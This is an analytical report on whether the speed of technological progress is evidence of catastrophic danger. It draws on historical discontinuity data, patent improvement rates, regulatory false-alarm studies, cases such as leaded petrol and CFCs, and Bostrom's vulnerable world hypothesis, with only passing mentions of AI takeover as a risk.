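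A commenter thought the argument was circular. Michael Faraday's work in the early nineteenth century was a great advance, but nobody at the time believed that technological progress could end humanity. His work counts as dangerous only to someone who already thinks that it helped lead to AI and that AI is an existential risk. The commenter said that progress posed no such risk until about 1945, so Flint could not appeal to a long history of it.

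Flint replied that every existential risk concerns a catastrophe that has not happened, since nobody would be here to discuss one that had. Bioweapons, for example, have never caused one, but people still consider them a risk. He proposed judging the risk at any time by how close humanity was coming to danger and how poorly it was coordinating, and he questioned whether people's beliefs at the time should settle the matter.

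Flint is right that his argument is not circular. Even without AI, nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens make the present more dangerous than the distant past. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at about one in 1,000 from nuclear war and one in 30 from engineered pandemics. His figure for all natural causes together was one in 10,000. These are personal judgements, but unless they are wrong by a large factor, the overall risk has risen.

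But the commenter is right that the history proves little. If the risk was close to zero until 1945, then farming, steam power and electricity all increased human power but barely increased the risk. A few later inventions account for most of the rise, and so few cases are a weak basis for predicting the effect of the next gain in power.

The history also cannot show whether a gain in power is dangerous because of its speed or its size. If people had taken 500 years longer to develop nuclear weapons, they would still have ended up with them. To show that speed matters, Flint would need to compare societies that gained similar powers at different rates, but only one civilisation has ever acquired the power to destroy itself. The example of the teenager explains how a slower gain could be safer, but it assumes that wisdom grows with time, and the history is not a test of that assumption.

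### A century of progress in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) illustrate the effects of extreme speed by imagining that everything that happened between 1925 and 2025 took place in ten years. In this scenario, the United States starts the Manhattan Project in October 1926 and drops an atomic bomb on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer an ultimatum.

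As in the growth model, the trouble comes from uneven acceleration, because AI would speed up research much more than it would speed up human thought, learning or official timetables. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to living through the real century while awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. Research would also accelerate unevenly across fields, since mathematics, computer science and computational biology could advance very quickly, while fields that need slow or expensive experiments would lag behind.

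They think a century of progress in a decade is likely once AI systems can match human researchers. In their simplest model, this requires research effort to grow about 1,000-fold over the decade. They raise this to 10,000-fold to allow for limited equipment and slow experiments, but expect the research capacity of AI to grow at least ten-billion-fold.

That leaves an enormous margin, but the allowance for experiments is an assumption. Extra thinking cannot replace an experiment that has to run for years. MacAskill and Moorhouse answer that a century of average progress could come mostly from fields that need few experiments. That may be true, but a century's worth of progress in mathematics would not bring a century's worth of new weapons and social upheaval. The dangers could therefore arrive much more slowly than the average rate of progress suggests.

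They call the most important problems that would follow "grand challenges". A development is a grand challenge if decisions about it change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1% of the difference in value between immediate extinction and the best possible outcome. This is a much lower standard than existential catastrophe. Their examples include takeover by AI, new weapons, extreme concentration of power, the treatment of AI systems that may deserve moral consideration, and the ownership of resources in space.

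Most of these challenges do not depend on speed. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that society would face many grand challenges anyway, and they do not claim that accelerated progress would be worse than ordinary progress. But compression makes several challenges arrive close together, before people can learn from their mistakes with the earlier ones.

Some dangers come more directly from the speed of change. If economies grow by 3% a year, a country one year ahead of its rival has an economy 3% larger. If they double every year, the same lead makes its economy twice as large. If growth keeps accelerating, the advantage from a one-year lead increases over time. MacAskill and Moorhouse give a toy example in which an economy's size after t years is e^(t²). A country one year ahead has an economy e^(2t + 1) times as large as its rival's, or about 20 times as large after one year and 150 times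 after two. A short lead could give one country or company control over the rest. A state that expected a rival to overtake it might also attack while it still had the advantage.

These are the paper's best reasons for thinking that speed is dangerous in general, because they would apply to any technology that made economies grow fast enough. They also explain why mobile phones and solar panels are poor counterexamples. Both spread quickly, but neither made whole economies double in a year.

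MacAskill and Moorhouse also consider whether people could leave these problems to superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any person. They think some can wait. They see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology and technologies for changing people's preferences, which will probably arrive late, when AI can help to manage them. Governments could also postpone settling other star systems by agreeing not to send probes there for a time.

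Other challenges may arise before superintelligent AI is available to help. A small group could use moderately capable AI to seize a country, and would then control any better AI that came later. New weapons and AI that spreads persuasive falsehoods may also arrive too early for such help. Treaties and changes of leadership might remain slow even with it.

Some opportunities will disappear, such as a bargain between the United States and China to share power. Both might prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's future resources to a 20% chance of controlling everything. They can make that bargain only while neither knows who will win, because the winner would have no reason to share afterwards. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that people in 1925 could not have foreseen many of the next century's main developments, even if they had tried hard. Their division between urgent and postponable challenges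 depends on a similar forecast of the order in which inventions will arrive. This may be why they emphasise improving decision-making in general, which would help with challenges nobody has predicted.

### Polanyi and Olson on rapid economic change

Economic history offers evidence about rapid change that does not depend on forecasts about AI. In *The Great Transformation* (1944), Karl Polanyi argued that the rate of change often matters as much as its direction, because displaced people need time to find other work. He discussed the enclosures, in which English landowners fenced off open fields and common land, often to keep sheep. Many tenants lost their homes and livelihoods. Tudor and early Stuart governments passed laws against enclosure and sent commissioners to investigate it. Historians had dismissed these efforts as futile because enclosure continued, but Polanyi replied that slowing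 a change can be worthwhile even if nobody can stop it.

The dates are consistent with his account. The historian J. R. Wordie estimated in 1983 that landowners enclosed about 2% of England in the sixteenth century and 24% in the seventeenth. But these figures do not show that the Crown caused the slow start. Much of the later enclosure took place by agreement among landholders, so consent may have mattered as well as pace.

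The economist Mancur Olson argued more broadly in *Rapid Growth as a Destabilizing Force* (1963) that getting rich quickly could make a country less stable, even if rich countries were more stable than poor ones. Many people had believed that economic growth would protect poor countries from revolution. Olson's reasoning was that rapid growth moves people away from their families and villages. It gives some people new wealth without matching political influence or social standing, and it ruins others whose skills or businesses are no longer needed.

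Growth can even leave most people poorer. Suppose ten people each earn 100, and then two rise to 250 while the other eight fall to 90. Total income has risen by 22%.

Studies of national growth rates mostly contradict Olson. In *What Makes Democracies Endure?* (1996), Adam Przeworski and colleagues found that democracies were more likely to survive when their economies grew by more than 5% a year. Edward Miguel, Shanker Satyanath and Ernest Sergenti studied 41 African countries in *Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict* (2004), using changes in rainfall to separate the effect of growth on conflict from the effect of conflict on growth. They found that a drop of five percentage points in growth raised the likelihood of civil conflict the following year by about half. China's government also stayed in power through decades of rapid growth.

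Studies that look at who gains and who loses give Olson's argument more support. In *Commodity Price Shocks and Civil Conflict* (2013), Oeindrila Dube and Juan Vargas found that falling coffee prices led to more violence in Colombia's coffee regions, but rising oil prices led to more violence in its oil regions. A boom can therefore cause conflict when it gives armed groups more to fight over.

*Rage against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2020) examined the Captain Swing riots of the early 1830s, in which English farm workers destroyed the threshing machines that had taken over their winter work. Rioting was more common in places that had adopted the machines. The effect was weaker where workers could find other jobs and stronger where enclosure had already made them poor, much as Polanyi would have expected. However, the threshing machine dated from the 1780s, so the change was not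 rapid by modern standards. The loss of work seems to have mattered more than the speed of invention.

This evidence supports a claim about hardship and unrest, but not one about existential catastrophe. The Swing rioters killed almost nobody. The courts hanged 19 people and transported about 500 to Australia, but the country recovered. Olson was writing about revolutions, which can kill enormous numbers of people but so far have not destroyed humanity's prospects.

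Polanyi did connect economic change with much larger disasters, tracing fascism and the world wars to the breakdown of the nineteenth-century economic order. But he blamed the roughly century-long attempt to run society through self-regulating markets, so his explanation does not show that speed was the cause. Rapid economic change could still contribute to an existential catastrophe if it caused a revolution or war in a country with nuclear weapons. In that case, the weapons would be the main reason the outcome was worse than the riots of the 1830s.

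## How well speed picked out the dangerous technologies of the past

We can roughly check whether speed is evidence of danger by treating it like a medical test. A fast, harmless technology counts as a false alarm, and a slow, dangerous one counts as a miss.

### Why most alarms can be false and the sign still informative

Suppose that 1% of technologies have catastrophic potential. Half of those are fast, and so are a tenth of the harmless ones. Speed is then five times as common among dangerous technologies as among harmless ones, which is a likelihood ratio of 5. In a group of 10,000 technologies, the numbers would be:

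| | Fast | Slow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Harmless | 990 | 8,910 | 9,900 |

Only 50 of the 1,040 fast technologies are dangerous, or about 5%. Someone who raised an alarm about every fast technology would be wrong about 19 times out of 20 and would still miss half of the dangerous ones. But only about 0.6% of slow technologies are dangerous, so a fast technology is more than eight times as likely to be dangerous as a slow one.

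The false alarms outnumber the true ones because far more technologies are harmless than dangerous. Screening for a rare disease can produce more false positives than true ones for the same reason.

The same result follows from multiplying odds. Before anyone knows how fast a technology is, the odds that it is dangerous are 1 to 99, and a likelihood ratio of 5 raises them to 5 to 99. The ratio would have to be 99 for a fast technology to be as likely to be dangerous as not. If the base rate were 10% instead of 1%, a ratio of 5 would raise the chance to 36%.

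Nobody knows the true base rate, and it depends partly on how people count technologies. Counting software as one technology and weapons as 20 gives a higher figure than doing the reverse. The likelihood ratio is a little easier to estimate from history, though it also depends on which technologies are in the sample.

### AI Impacts' study of sudden jumps

The most systematic evidence is about discontinuities, or sudden jumps in progress. AI Impacts (2015) began collecting historical cases to learn whether AI might advance this way. By 2020 its researchers had examined 38 metrics, including the height of the tallest structure, the speed of messages across the Atlantic and the firing rate of guns.

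The researchers compared each new record with a straight line or an exponential curve, depending on the shape of the earlier trend. The record height for structures, for example, took about 7,000 years to rise from five metres to 13, and then the Egyptians built the 62.5-metre Pyramid of Djoser. They counted a jump if it was worth at least ten years of progress on the earlier trend, and called it large if it was worth more than 100 years.

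Many old trends are so noisy that a jump means little. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, therefore called a discontinuity robust if she judged that it clearly fell outside any plausible continuation of the trend. Of 88 discontinuities, 14 were both large and robust, and they came from ten events. AI Impacts did not rate these events for danger, so the ratings in the last column below are this report's own.

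| Event | Year | What jumped | Years of earlier progress | Clear catastrophic potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | About 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 100 | No |
| SS *Great Eastern* | 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 | No |
| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 | No |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 | No |
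| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude reached by an object | 227 | No |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 | No |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Length of a bridge span | Over 100 | No |
| First nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive effect per unit of weight | About 7,000 | Yes |
| First intercontinental ballistic missile | 1957 | Speed of delivering a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 | Yes |
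| YBa₂Cu₃O₇, a superconductor | 1987 | Warmest temperature of superconduction | 140 | No |

Two of the ten events clearly have catastrophic potential, and they are not independent. An intercontinental missile can threaten a civilisation mainly because it can carry a nuclear warhead. It sped up an existing danger by cutting the delivery time for a weapon between Moscow and New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes. Some of the other codings are debatable. The Paris Gun was a weapon, but its shells were small and it could hit only city-sized targets. John Alcock and Arthur Brown crossed the Atlantic in a converted bomber, and long-range bombers later carried atomic bombs, so a stricter coder might count their flight too.

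Lowering the threshold makes the alarms less accurate. Five more events produced robust jumps of between ten and 100 years: the warship HMS *Warrior*, the Eiffel Tower, the Fairey Delta 2 aircraft, metal pellets that scientists shot into space in 1957, and the Burj Khalifa skyscraper. None of these is a danger to civilisation, so the share of true alarms falls from two in ten to two in 15.

Twelve of the 38 metrics had at least one large, robust jump, and two of those 12 concern weapons with catastrophic potential. Of the other 26, which serve as the comparison group, the only one that clearly concerns such a weapon is the cost-effectiveness of explosives, which AI Impacts examined because of nuclear weapons. Two more, on chess programs and image recognition, concern AI. It seems fairest to leave these two out, since the danger of AI is what people disagree about.

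On this coding, 2 of the 12 metrics with a jump concern dangerous technologies (17%), compared with 1 of the 24 without one (4%). Jumps occurred in 2 of the 3 metrics for dangerous technologies and 10 of the 33 for harmless ones, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 2.2.

These figures support both sides. Eight of the ten alarms were false, as the over-generalisation objection would lead us to expect, and anyone who worried equally about all ten events would have worried mostly about bridges and telegraph cables. But the dangerous metrics had jumps more often than the harmless ones, which supports the claim that speed is evidence of danger. This support is weak, because if the three dangerous metrics had been placed at random among the 36, there would have been about a one in four chance of at least two being among the 12 with jumps.

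### How much the result depends on the sample and the metric

Small changes in the coding affect the likelihood ratio. It falls to 1.3 if we count the two AI metrics as dangerous, and rises to 3.3 if we remove the cost-effectiveness of explosives so that nuclear weapons do not appear on both sides of the comparison.

A larger problem is that the researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. AI Impacts says its results give at most a loose upper bound on how common jumps are in similar trends. Nuclear weapons were almost certain to be included because people already used them as a standard example of sudden progress. Dangerous technologies that developed gradually were much less likely to be included, so the sample probably contains too few cases that a test based on speed would miss.

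Whether a technology counts as fast can also depend on the metric. Over about 1,000 years, chemical explosives improved from roughly half the effect of the same weight of TNT to twice its effect. The bomb that destroyed Nagasaki had about 4,500 times the effect of the same weight of TNT. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that this jump was equal to about 7,000 years of earlier progress, and to more than 3,000 years under other reasonable assumptions about the trend.

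Someone who tracked only the price of explosive power, however, would probably have noticed nothing remarkable in 1945. Building one more bomb of the 1946 type cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, in 2014 dollars. TNT itself cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920, and ammonium nitrate about $5,600 for the same energy. If we spread the cost of the whole Manhattan Project over the nine bombs the United States had built by 1946, the figure for the bombs rises to $111,000 per ton. AI Impacts considers this evidence weak, partly because the older prices cover only the explosive and not the rest of the bomb.

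AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests that progress may be smoother on the metrics people care about most, because people search hard for small improvements and usually find some. The wider data fit this idea. Features of products, such as the size of a ship, made up only 16 of the 38 metrics but accounted for 73 of the 88 discontinuities. The six metrics closest to a product's purpose had two discontinuities in total, neither large.

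Some of the jumps are also less impressive than they look. The first Atlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send a message of 98 words, so a ship would have been quicker for messages longer than about 1,400 words. The size of large warships had been growing faster than exponentially, and measured against that trend the *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years ahead of its time. Measured against an exponential trend, it was about 400 years ahead.

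A jump may come too late to serve as a warning. The record for explosive effect per unit of weight jumped only once the atomic bomb existed. But Grace thinks an observer could have predicted the ballistic missile. Rockets were improving faster than aircraft, and a ballistic missile must travel very fast to cross an ocean. Once rockets had the range, the speed record was bound to jump. In that case, the steady rate of improvement would have been a better warning than the jump.

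The record also cannot contain human extinction, so the danger column in the table depends on judgements about what nuclear war could do. If a technology had carried a serious risk of ending humanity, but nobody recognised the risk and humanity was lucky, the table would list it as harmless.

### Improvement rates in patent data

Most technologies never have a large jump, so a test based on improvement rates can cover many more of them. In *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020) sorted US patents into 1,757 domains and estimated how quickly performance improves in each. A domain is a group of inventions that do the same job using the same scientific knowledge.

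According to MIT News' *A comprehensive study of technological change*, earlier researchers at MIT had measured improvement rates in only 30 domains, covering less than 15% of US patents. The new study's researchers could not measure the other domains directly, so they estimated those rates from citations between patents. They used the average importance of a domain's patents within the citation network, which had turned out to be a useful guide to its improvement rate.

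In the version published in 2021, the rates range from 2% a year, for mechanical devices that remove hair and wrinkles, to 216%, for software that exchanges information with users over several channels. A technology takes 35 years to double its performance at 2% a year and about seven months at 216%. More than 80% of domains improve by less than 25% a year. The fast domains are mostly software, including all of the 20 fastest in the 2020 version.

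The domains closest to known catastrophic dangers are not among the fastest-improving. Methods that use enzymes and nucleic acids, which include much of genetic engineering, improve by 5.6% a year, the slowest rate among the 50 largest domains. Weapons that do not use explosives are among the 20 slowest domains overall, though few of them could threaten a civilisation. The fastest domain seems to pose little threat. On this evidence, a fast improvement rate looks like a poor indicator of catastrophic potential, and biology's slow rate may make it look safer than it is.

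The evidence doesn't support a stronger conclusion, partly because the lists of the fastest, slowest and largest domains contain none for nuclear weapons or explosives, so the clearest dangerous case is missing from the comparison. Patents would be a poor guide to nuclear weapons anyway, because US law has barred patents on inventions useful only in atomic weapons since 1946.

A broad domain's average rate of improvement can also hide a cheap, rapidly improving method, even if that method is the source of the danger. Genome sequencing, for example, has become cheaper very quickly, but a domain that covers many kinds of laboratory work can still improve slowly on average.

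The estimates for software are the hardest to verify. Anuraag Singh, the lead author, told MIT News that researchers have rarely, if ever, measured performance over long periods in software or clinical medicine. The domains that stand out most are therefore among those where the method has been directly checked the least.

Even a perfect set of rates would produce many false alarms. Fewer than 352 of the 1,757 domains improve by 25% a year or more. If 18 domains, about 1%, were dangerous and all of them were in this fast group, only about 5% of the group would be dangerous. AI would probably be in the group, but so would much ordinary business software, and the improvement rate could not separate them.

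Singh recommends the rates to managers, investors and policymakers because "technologies that improve faster win the market". The researchers did not design them to measure danger. But a technology that wins the market will affect more people, for good or ill, so the rates may still be a reasonable guide to which technologies deserve a closer look.

### Recombinant DNA and self-replicating machines

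People have also raised alarms for reasons other than measured speed, and some of the best-known alarms seem to have been false. In the early 1970s, Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen found a way to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. The Scientist's *Another Asilomar* recounts fears that a common laboratory bacterium carrying the wrong genes could transmit cancer.

Scientists responded unusually quickly. In July 1974, a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter in *Science* that asked researchers to stop such work until an international conference could assess the hazards. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls the pause the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science, and says that everyone observed it despite protests from many scientists. The conference met at Asilomar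 in California in February 1975. The US government issued safety guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years.

The feared outbreak never came, and nobody has traced an epidemic of cancer to recombinant DNA. In 1982 US regulators approved human insulin made by engineered bacteria. Precautions that prevent harm can make a real danger look like a false alarm, but the record stayed good after regulators relaxed the rules and far more laboratories took up the technique, so the original fear was probably much exaggerated. *The recombinant DNA controversy* (Berg and Singer, 1995), a retrospective by two of the conference's organisers, describes the conference as the start of an exceptional era for science and for public discussion of science policy.

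It is less clear whether the technology itself was harmless. Recombinant DNA helped lead to methods that could let someone design a dangerous pathogen, and Ord puts the risk from engineered pandemics at one in 30, among his highest estimates for any single danger. The scientists of 1974 may have been wrong about accidents with laboratory bacteria but right that the field could become dangerous. They were worried about what the organisms might do, not how quickly genetic engineering was improving. A test based on improvement rates would probably not have flagged the technology as dangerous.

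The fear of self-replicating nanomachines is more purely about speed. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler imagined a microscopic machine that could copy itself in 1,000 seconds. After ten hours there would be more than 68 billion of them, and in less than two days they would outweigh the Earth, if they did not run out of materials. In the growth model, the harm would double about every 17 minutes, far too fast for people to respond.

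Nobody has built such a machine. In 2004, Drexler and Chris Phoenix argued that nobody would need one, because factories could make things on a molecular scale without machines that survive and reproduce on their own. The case is usually considered a false alarm, although the machine would have been extremely dangerous if it had worked as Drexler described. The mistake was to expect the technology to arrive, so the case is better evidence about forecasts of fast technologies than about the technologies themselves.

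### How often regulators raise false alarms

Individual cases cannot show how common false alarms are. In *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) tried to count them. They searched for cases in which someone claimed that governments had regulated a health or environmental risk that did not exist, and found 88.

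Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, describe the results. A case counted as a regulatory false positive only if the authorities had acted on a suspected risk and later evidence showed, with high confidence, that the activity did not pose it. Four of the 88 met this standard:

- In 1971, the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra maize because it wrongly expected a crop disease to be as destructive as it had been the year before.
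- In 1976, the US government tried to vaccinate the whole population against swine flu.
- In 1977, the United States required a warning label on the sweetener saccharin, which causes bladder cancer in rats but apparently not in people.
- US regulators were slow to allow companies to irradiate food, although irradiation kills germs and makes food last longer.

About a third of the 88 cases turned out to be real risks. One was acid rain, which critics had dismissed but which damaged spruce and fir forests in the eastern United States. The evidence for another third was still uncertain. That group included mobile phones, because in 2013 there was little evidence about the effects of using them for more than ten years. In 2024, a review for the World Health Organization found no link between mobile phones and brain cancer.

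The 88 cases were a sample of complaints about regulatory alarms. The result therefore shows that critics of regulation often complain without good evidence. It does not show how often regulators are right, or that fewer than 5% of all regulatory alarms are false.

Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that the researchers had labelled uncertain risks as real, sometimes by treating a statistical association as proof of cause or a regulator's deliberately cautious assumption as a measurement. Such criteria could classify a nonexistent risk as real, which would be another reason for finding so few false alarms. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might sort the cases somewhat differently. If every uncertain case eventually proved harmless, the share of false alarms could rise from under 5% to more than a third.

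Their definition also excludes any scare that led to no regulation, such as the claim that the vaccine for measles, mumps and rubella causes autism. That claim was false and did harm, because some parents stopped vaccinating their children, but no government had restricted the vaccine.

Few of the four confirmed cases have much to do with fast technologies. Two concerned diseases, and manufacturers had sold saccharin for decades before anyone proposed a warning label. The swine flu case is still useful because the expected speed of the hazard led officials to act on weak evidence.

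In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill, and one died. The virus resembled the one that caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed tens of millions of people. Officials remembered that in 1957 doctors had given only about a quarter of the vaccine doses before massive outbreaks began. One adviser suggested making a vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of a pandemic. The head of the Center for Disease Control and others thought that distributing it at that point would take too long.

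President Ford therefore committed $135 million to producing vaccines. About 40 million of 200 million Americans were vaccinated, and a small number suffered serious side effects, including some deaths. The pandemic did not come. Hansen and Tickner nevertheless doubt that the decision was an overreaction, given what scientists knew and how many people could have died. When a hazard can develop faster than people can respond, waiting for good evidence may mean acting too late, but acting early means accepting some false alarms.

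### Harms that built up slowly

The misses are technologies that did great harm without ever looking fast. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* includes a chapter on leaded petrol. The agency's earlier volume covered only cases in which people had warnings and did not act in time, so the cases are useful for studying delay but not for estimating how common it is. The table compares three of them with recombinant DNA.

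| Technology | First use | Early warning | Strong evidence of harm | Major action | From first use to action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Early 1970s | 1974 | None for the feared harm | Moratorium, 1974 | About a year |
| Leaded petrol | 1923 | By 1925 | 1970s | First US limits, 1973 | 50 years |
| Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) | About 1930 | 1974 | 1985 | Montreal Protocol, 1987 | About 57 years |
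| Fossil fuels in steam engines | 1712 | 1896 | 1980s | United Nations climate convention, 1992 | 280 years |

The delays had different causes. For leaded petrol, the warning came almost at once, when workers died at plants that made the additive. In 1925 the US Surgeon General held a conference on the danger, but the committee he appointed found no good grounds for a ban, and sales continued. The harm to the public was hard to see because lead affected nearly everyone a little. In 1979 Herbert Needleman and colleagues reported that children with more lead in their teeth did worse on intelligence tests. The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996.

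People took 44 years to notice that CFCs could damage the ozone layer, and only 13 more to agree on a treaty. The engineer Thomas Midgley introduced them as a safer replacement for refrigerants that were poisonous or could catch fire. CFCs hardly react with anything, which made them safe in a kitchen but also allowed them to drift up unchanged to the ozone layer, where sunlight breaks them down. Nobody was looking for damage there, and British scientists didn't report the Antarctic ozone hole until 1985.

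The three technologies differ in how clearly they could have caused a catastrophe. Leaded petrol probably could not have brought down a civilisation, though it damaged the health of enormous numbers of people. The United Nations Environment Programme estimates that ending its use prevents more than 1.2 million early deaths a year. Unlimited use of CFCs might have come closer to bringing down a civilisation. Fossil fuels could cause harm on that scale if warming went far enough, although experts disagree about how likely that is.

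Whether a test based on speed would have missed these three again depends on how speed is measured. None of them is known for rapid improvement, but leaded petrol spread quickly, and most petrol sold in the United States contained lead by the late 1930s. Production of the two main CFCs grew roughly twentyfold between 1950 and 1974, doubling about every five and a half years. Mobile phone subscriptions and solar capacity doubled in less than half that time, so any growth threshold low enough to catch CFCs would also have caught both of those harmless technologies.

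Fossil fuels would have been even harder to identify as dangerous by their speed. Their carbon dioxide emissions have grown by about 3% a year since 1850, doubling roughly every 23 years. Emissions still doubled about four times in the 96 years between the first calculation of the greenhouse effect and the climate convention. In the growth model, a harm that doubled every six months would grow just as much during a two-year response. Fossil fuel emissions grew faster than people responded because the response was so slow, and a test that considers only the technology cannot detect that.

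These substances also accumulate, so the harm they do can increase every year even if emissions do not grow. One of the main CFCs stays in the atmosphere for about a century. Scientists advising the Montreal Protocol expect the ozone layer over Antarctica to recover around 2066, nearly 80 years after governments signed the treaty.

The record can settle little, because adding these misses to AI Impacts' data changes the result substantially. If leaded petrol, CFCs and fossil fuels each counted as one dangerous metric without a large jump, two of six dangerous metrics would have had jumps, compared with ten of the 33 harmless ones. The likelihood ratio would fall from 2.2 to 1.1, making speed almost no evidence of danger.

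But adding only slow technologies that proved harmful would be unfair, because many slow technologies, such as zips and door hinges, did no great harm. If we added 300 harmless technologies and 15 of them had jumped, the ratio would rise to 4.4. A reliable estimate would need a random sample of technologies, with someone judging each one's danger before looking at its speed. Grace listed a more random sample among the open questions in 2020.

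## What separates dangerous technologies from merely fast ones

Speed is at best a weak sign of danger, so an answer to the over-generalisation objection needs some other feature that nuclear weapons have and mobile phones lack. Writers on catastrophic risk have proposed several: how much harm a technology can do, whether it copies itself, how many people can obtain it, whether defenders can stop an attack, whether anyone can reverse the damage, and whether the technology acts without human direction.

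### Destructive scale

Most technologies cannot do enough harm to threaten a civilisation, however fast they spread. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sets the threshold at harm as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population (about 1.2 billion people today), or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Humanity might recover from such harm, so this threshold is lower than existential catastrophe.

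People can sometimes recognise very early how destructive a technology could be. *The Invisible Future*, a book chapter on warnings about technology, recalls that Albert Einstein urged watchfulness about nuclear research in his 1939 letter to President Roosevelt. He warned that a single bomb, carried by boat, might destroy a whole port. The warning was based on the physics of chain reactions, six years before the atomic bomb brought a sudden jump in explosive power.

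The physics is not always so easy to get right. Before the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, scientists predicted an explosion of four to eight megatons. It released 15, because a form of lithium they had expected to contribute nothing supplied much of the energy. About a decade earlier, nuclear physicists had relied on a calculation that a nuclear explosion would not set fire to the atmosphere. Bostrom thinks humanity was lucky that the calculation about the atmosphere was the one physicists got right.

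### Self-replication

In *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued that robots, engineered organisms and nanomachines can copy themselves, which makes them dangerous in a way that earlier weapons were not. A bomb explodes once, so doing twice as much damage takes roughly twice as many bombs. But if an infection starts with one person and everyone infected infects two others, the 33rd round alone would produce more than 8 billion cases.

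Joy also thought these technologies would be easier to obtain. Building nuclear weapons took rare materials and secret information, and chemical and biological weapons tended to need large programmes. He feared that knowledge alone would be enough to misuse the newer technologies.

Joy's argument does not depend on sudden change. When he described his worries to the computer designer Danny Hillis, Hillis answered that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. But Joy thought that a series of small advances, each sensible on its own, could add up to great power and great danger.

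His forecasts have a mixed record. He thought the key breakthrough for building with molecular machines was quite likely within 20 years, but it did not come. He was more accurate about computer networks, where he thought self-copying programs could at worst disable a machine or take down a network. In 2017 the NotPetya program spread from Ukrainian accounting software to companies around the world and caused damage that the US government estimated at about $10 billion, which is far below Bostrom's threshold.

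The danger of a self-replicating technology depends on how much harm each copy can do. Crops and farm animals reproduce too, so self-replication is not dangerous by itself. The weakened virus in the oral polio vaccine copies itself and can spread to people who never received a dose. This usually helps to protect them, but in rare cases the virus regains the ability to cause paralysis.

### Ease of access, and attack against defence

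Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball, so continued technological development will eventually make devastation extremely likely unless people change how they govern the world. At present, he argues, states cannot watch everyone closely enough to stop every small group from causing harm, and they have no reliable way to solve global problems together. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. He does not claim the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

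He illustrates it by imagining that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. A real bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. The imaginary bomb would be about as destructive, but governments could not keep it from people who wanted to use it.

This is one of four ways in which he thinks a technology could make the world vulnerable:

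| Type | What goes wrong | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| Type-1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Nuclear bombs made from everyday materials |
| Type-2a | Powerful states have a strong incentive to use enormously destructive weapons | A nuclear first strike that leaves the enemy unable to retaliate |
| Type-2b | Many people gain from actions that each do a little damage | Global warming several times worse than scientists expect |
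| Type-0 | People use a technology without realising that it will cause a disaster | A physics experiment that destroys the planet |

A technology that is harder for small groups to use can be just as dangerous if it is more destructive, and the reverse. If five moderately skilled people could build one small nuclear bomb in a year, Bostrom thinks the great majority of cities might survive. If the same team could instead make a pathogen capable of killing billions, he expects civilisation would probably fall within a few years, because only one group would have to succeed.

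The danger of a destructive technology depends heavily on how many people can use it. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass destruction whatever the penalty. At a rate of one in a million, the expected number of attackers is 0.01 if 10,000 people can use the technology and 100 if 100 million can. The speed at which the technology improved is not part of this calculation.

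Powerful states can also be dangerous when the people involved have ordinary motives. In the Cold War, submarines carrying nuclear missiles were very hard to find, so neither side could expect to destroy all the other's weapons in a surprise attack. Bostrom imagines a technology that made submarines easy to track, which would give each side a reason to strike first. Vold and Harris, in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?* (2021), discuss the possibility that AI could create this situation by improving surveillance and underwater drones. A government might have a reason to strike first even if it only believed that its rival had such a system.

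Ordinary motives are also enough to cause serious harm when many people each do a little damage. Bostrom suggests that a private gain of less than 1% of income might persuade half the world's population to take a harmful action. Chlorofluorocarbons and fossil fuels did their damage this way, through many buyers who didn't have to want the harm and couldn't have caused it alone.

Whether attackers have the advantage depends partly on what defenders must protect. An attacker can release a contagious disease anywhere, while defenders may need to vaccinate whole countries. Bostrom notes that protective technologies may be much harder to develop than destructive ones, and that a full defence against nuclear weapons may never be possible.

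### Irreversibility and action without human direction

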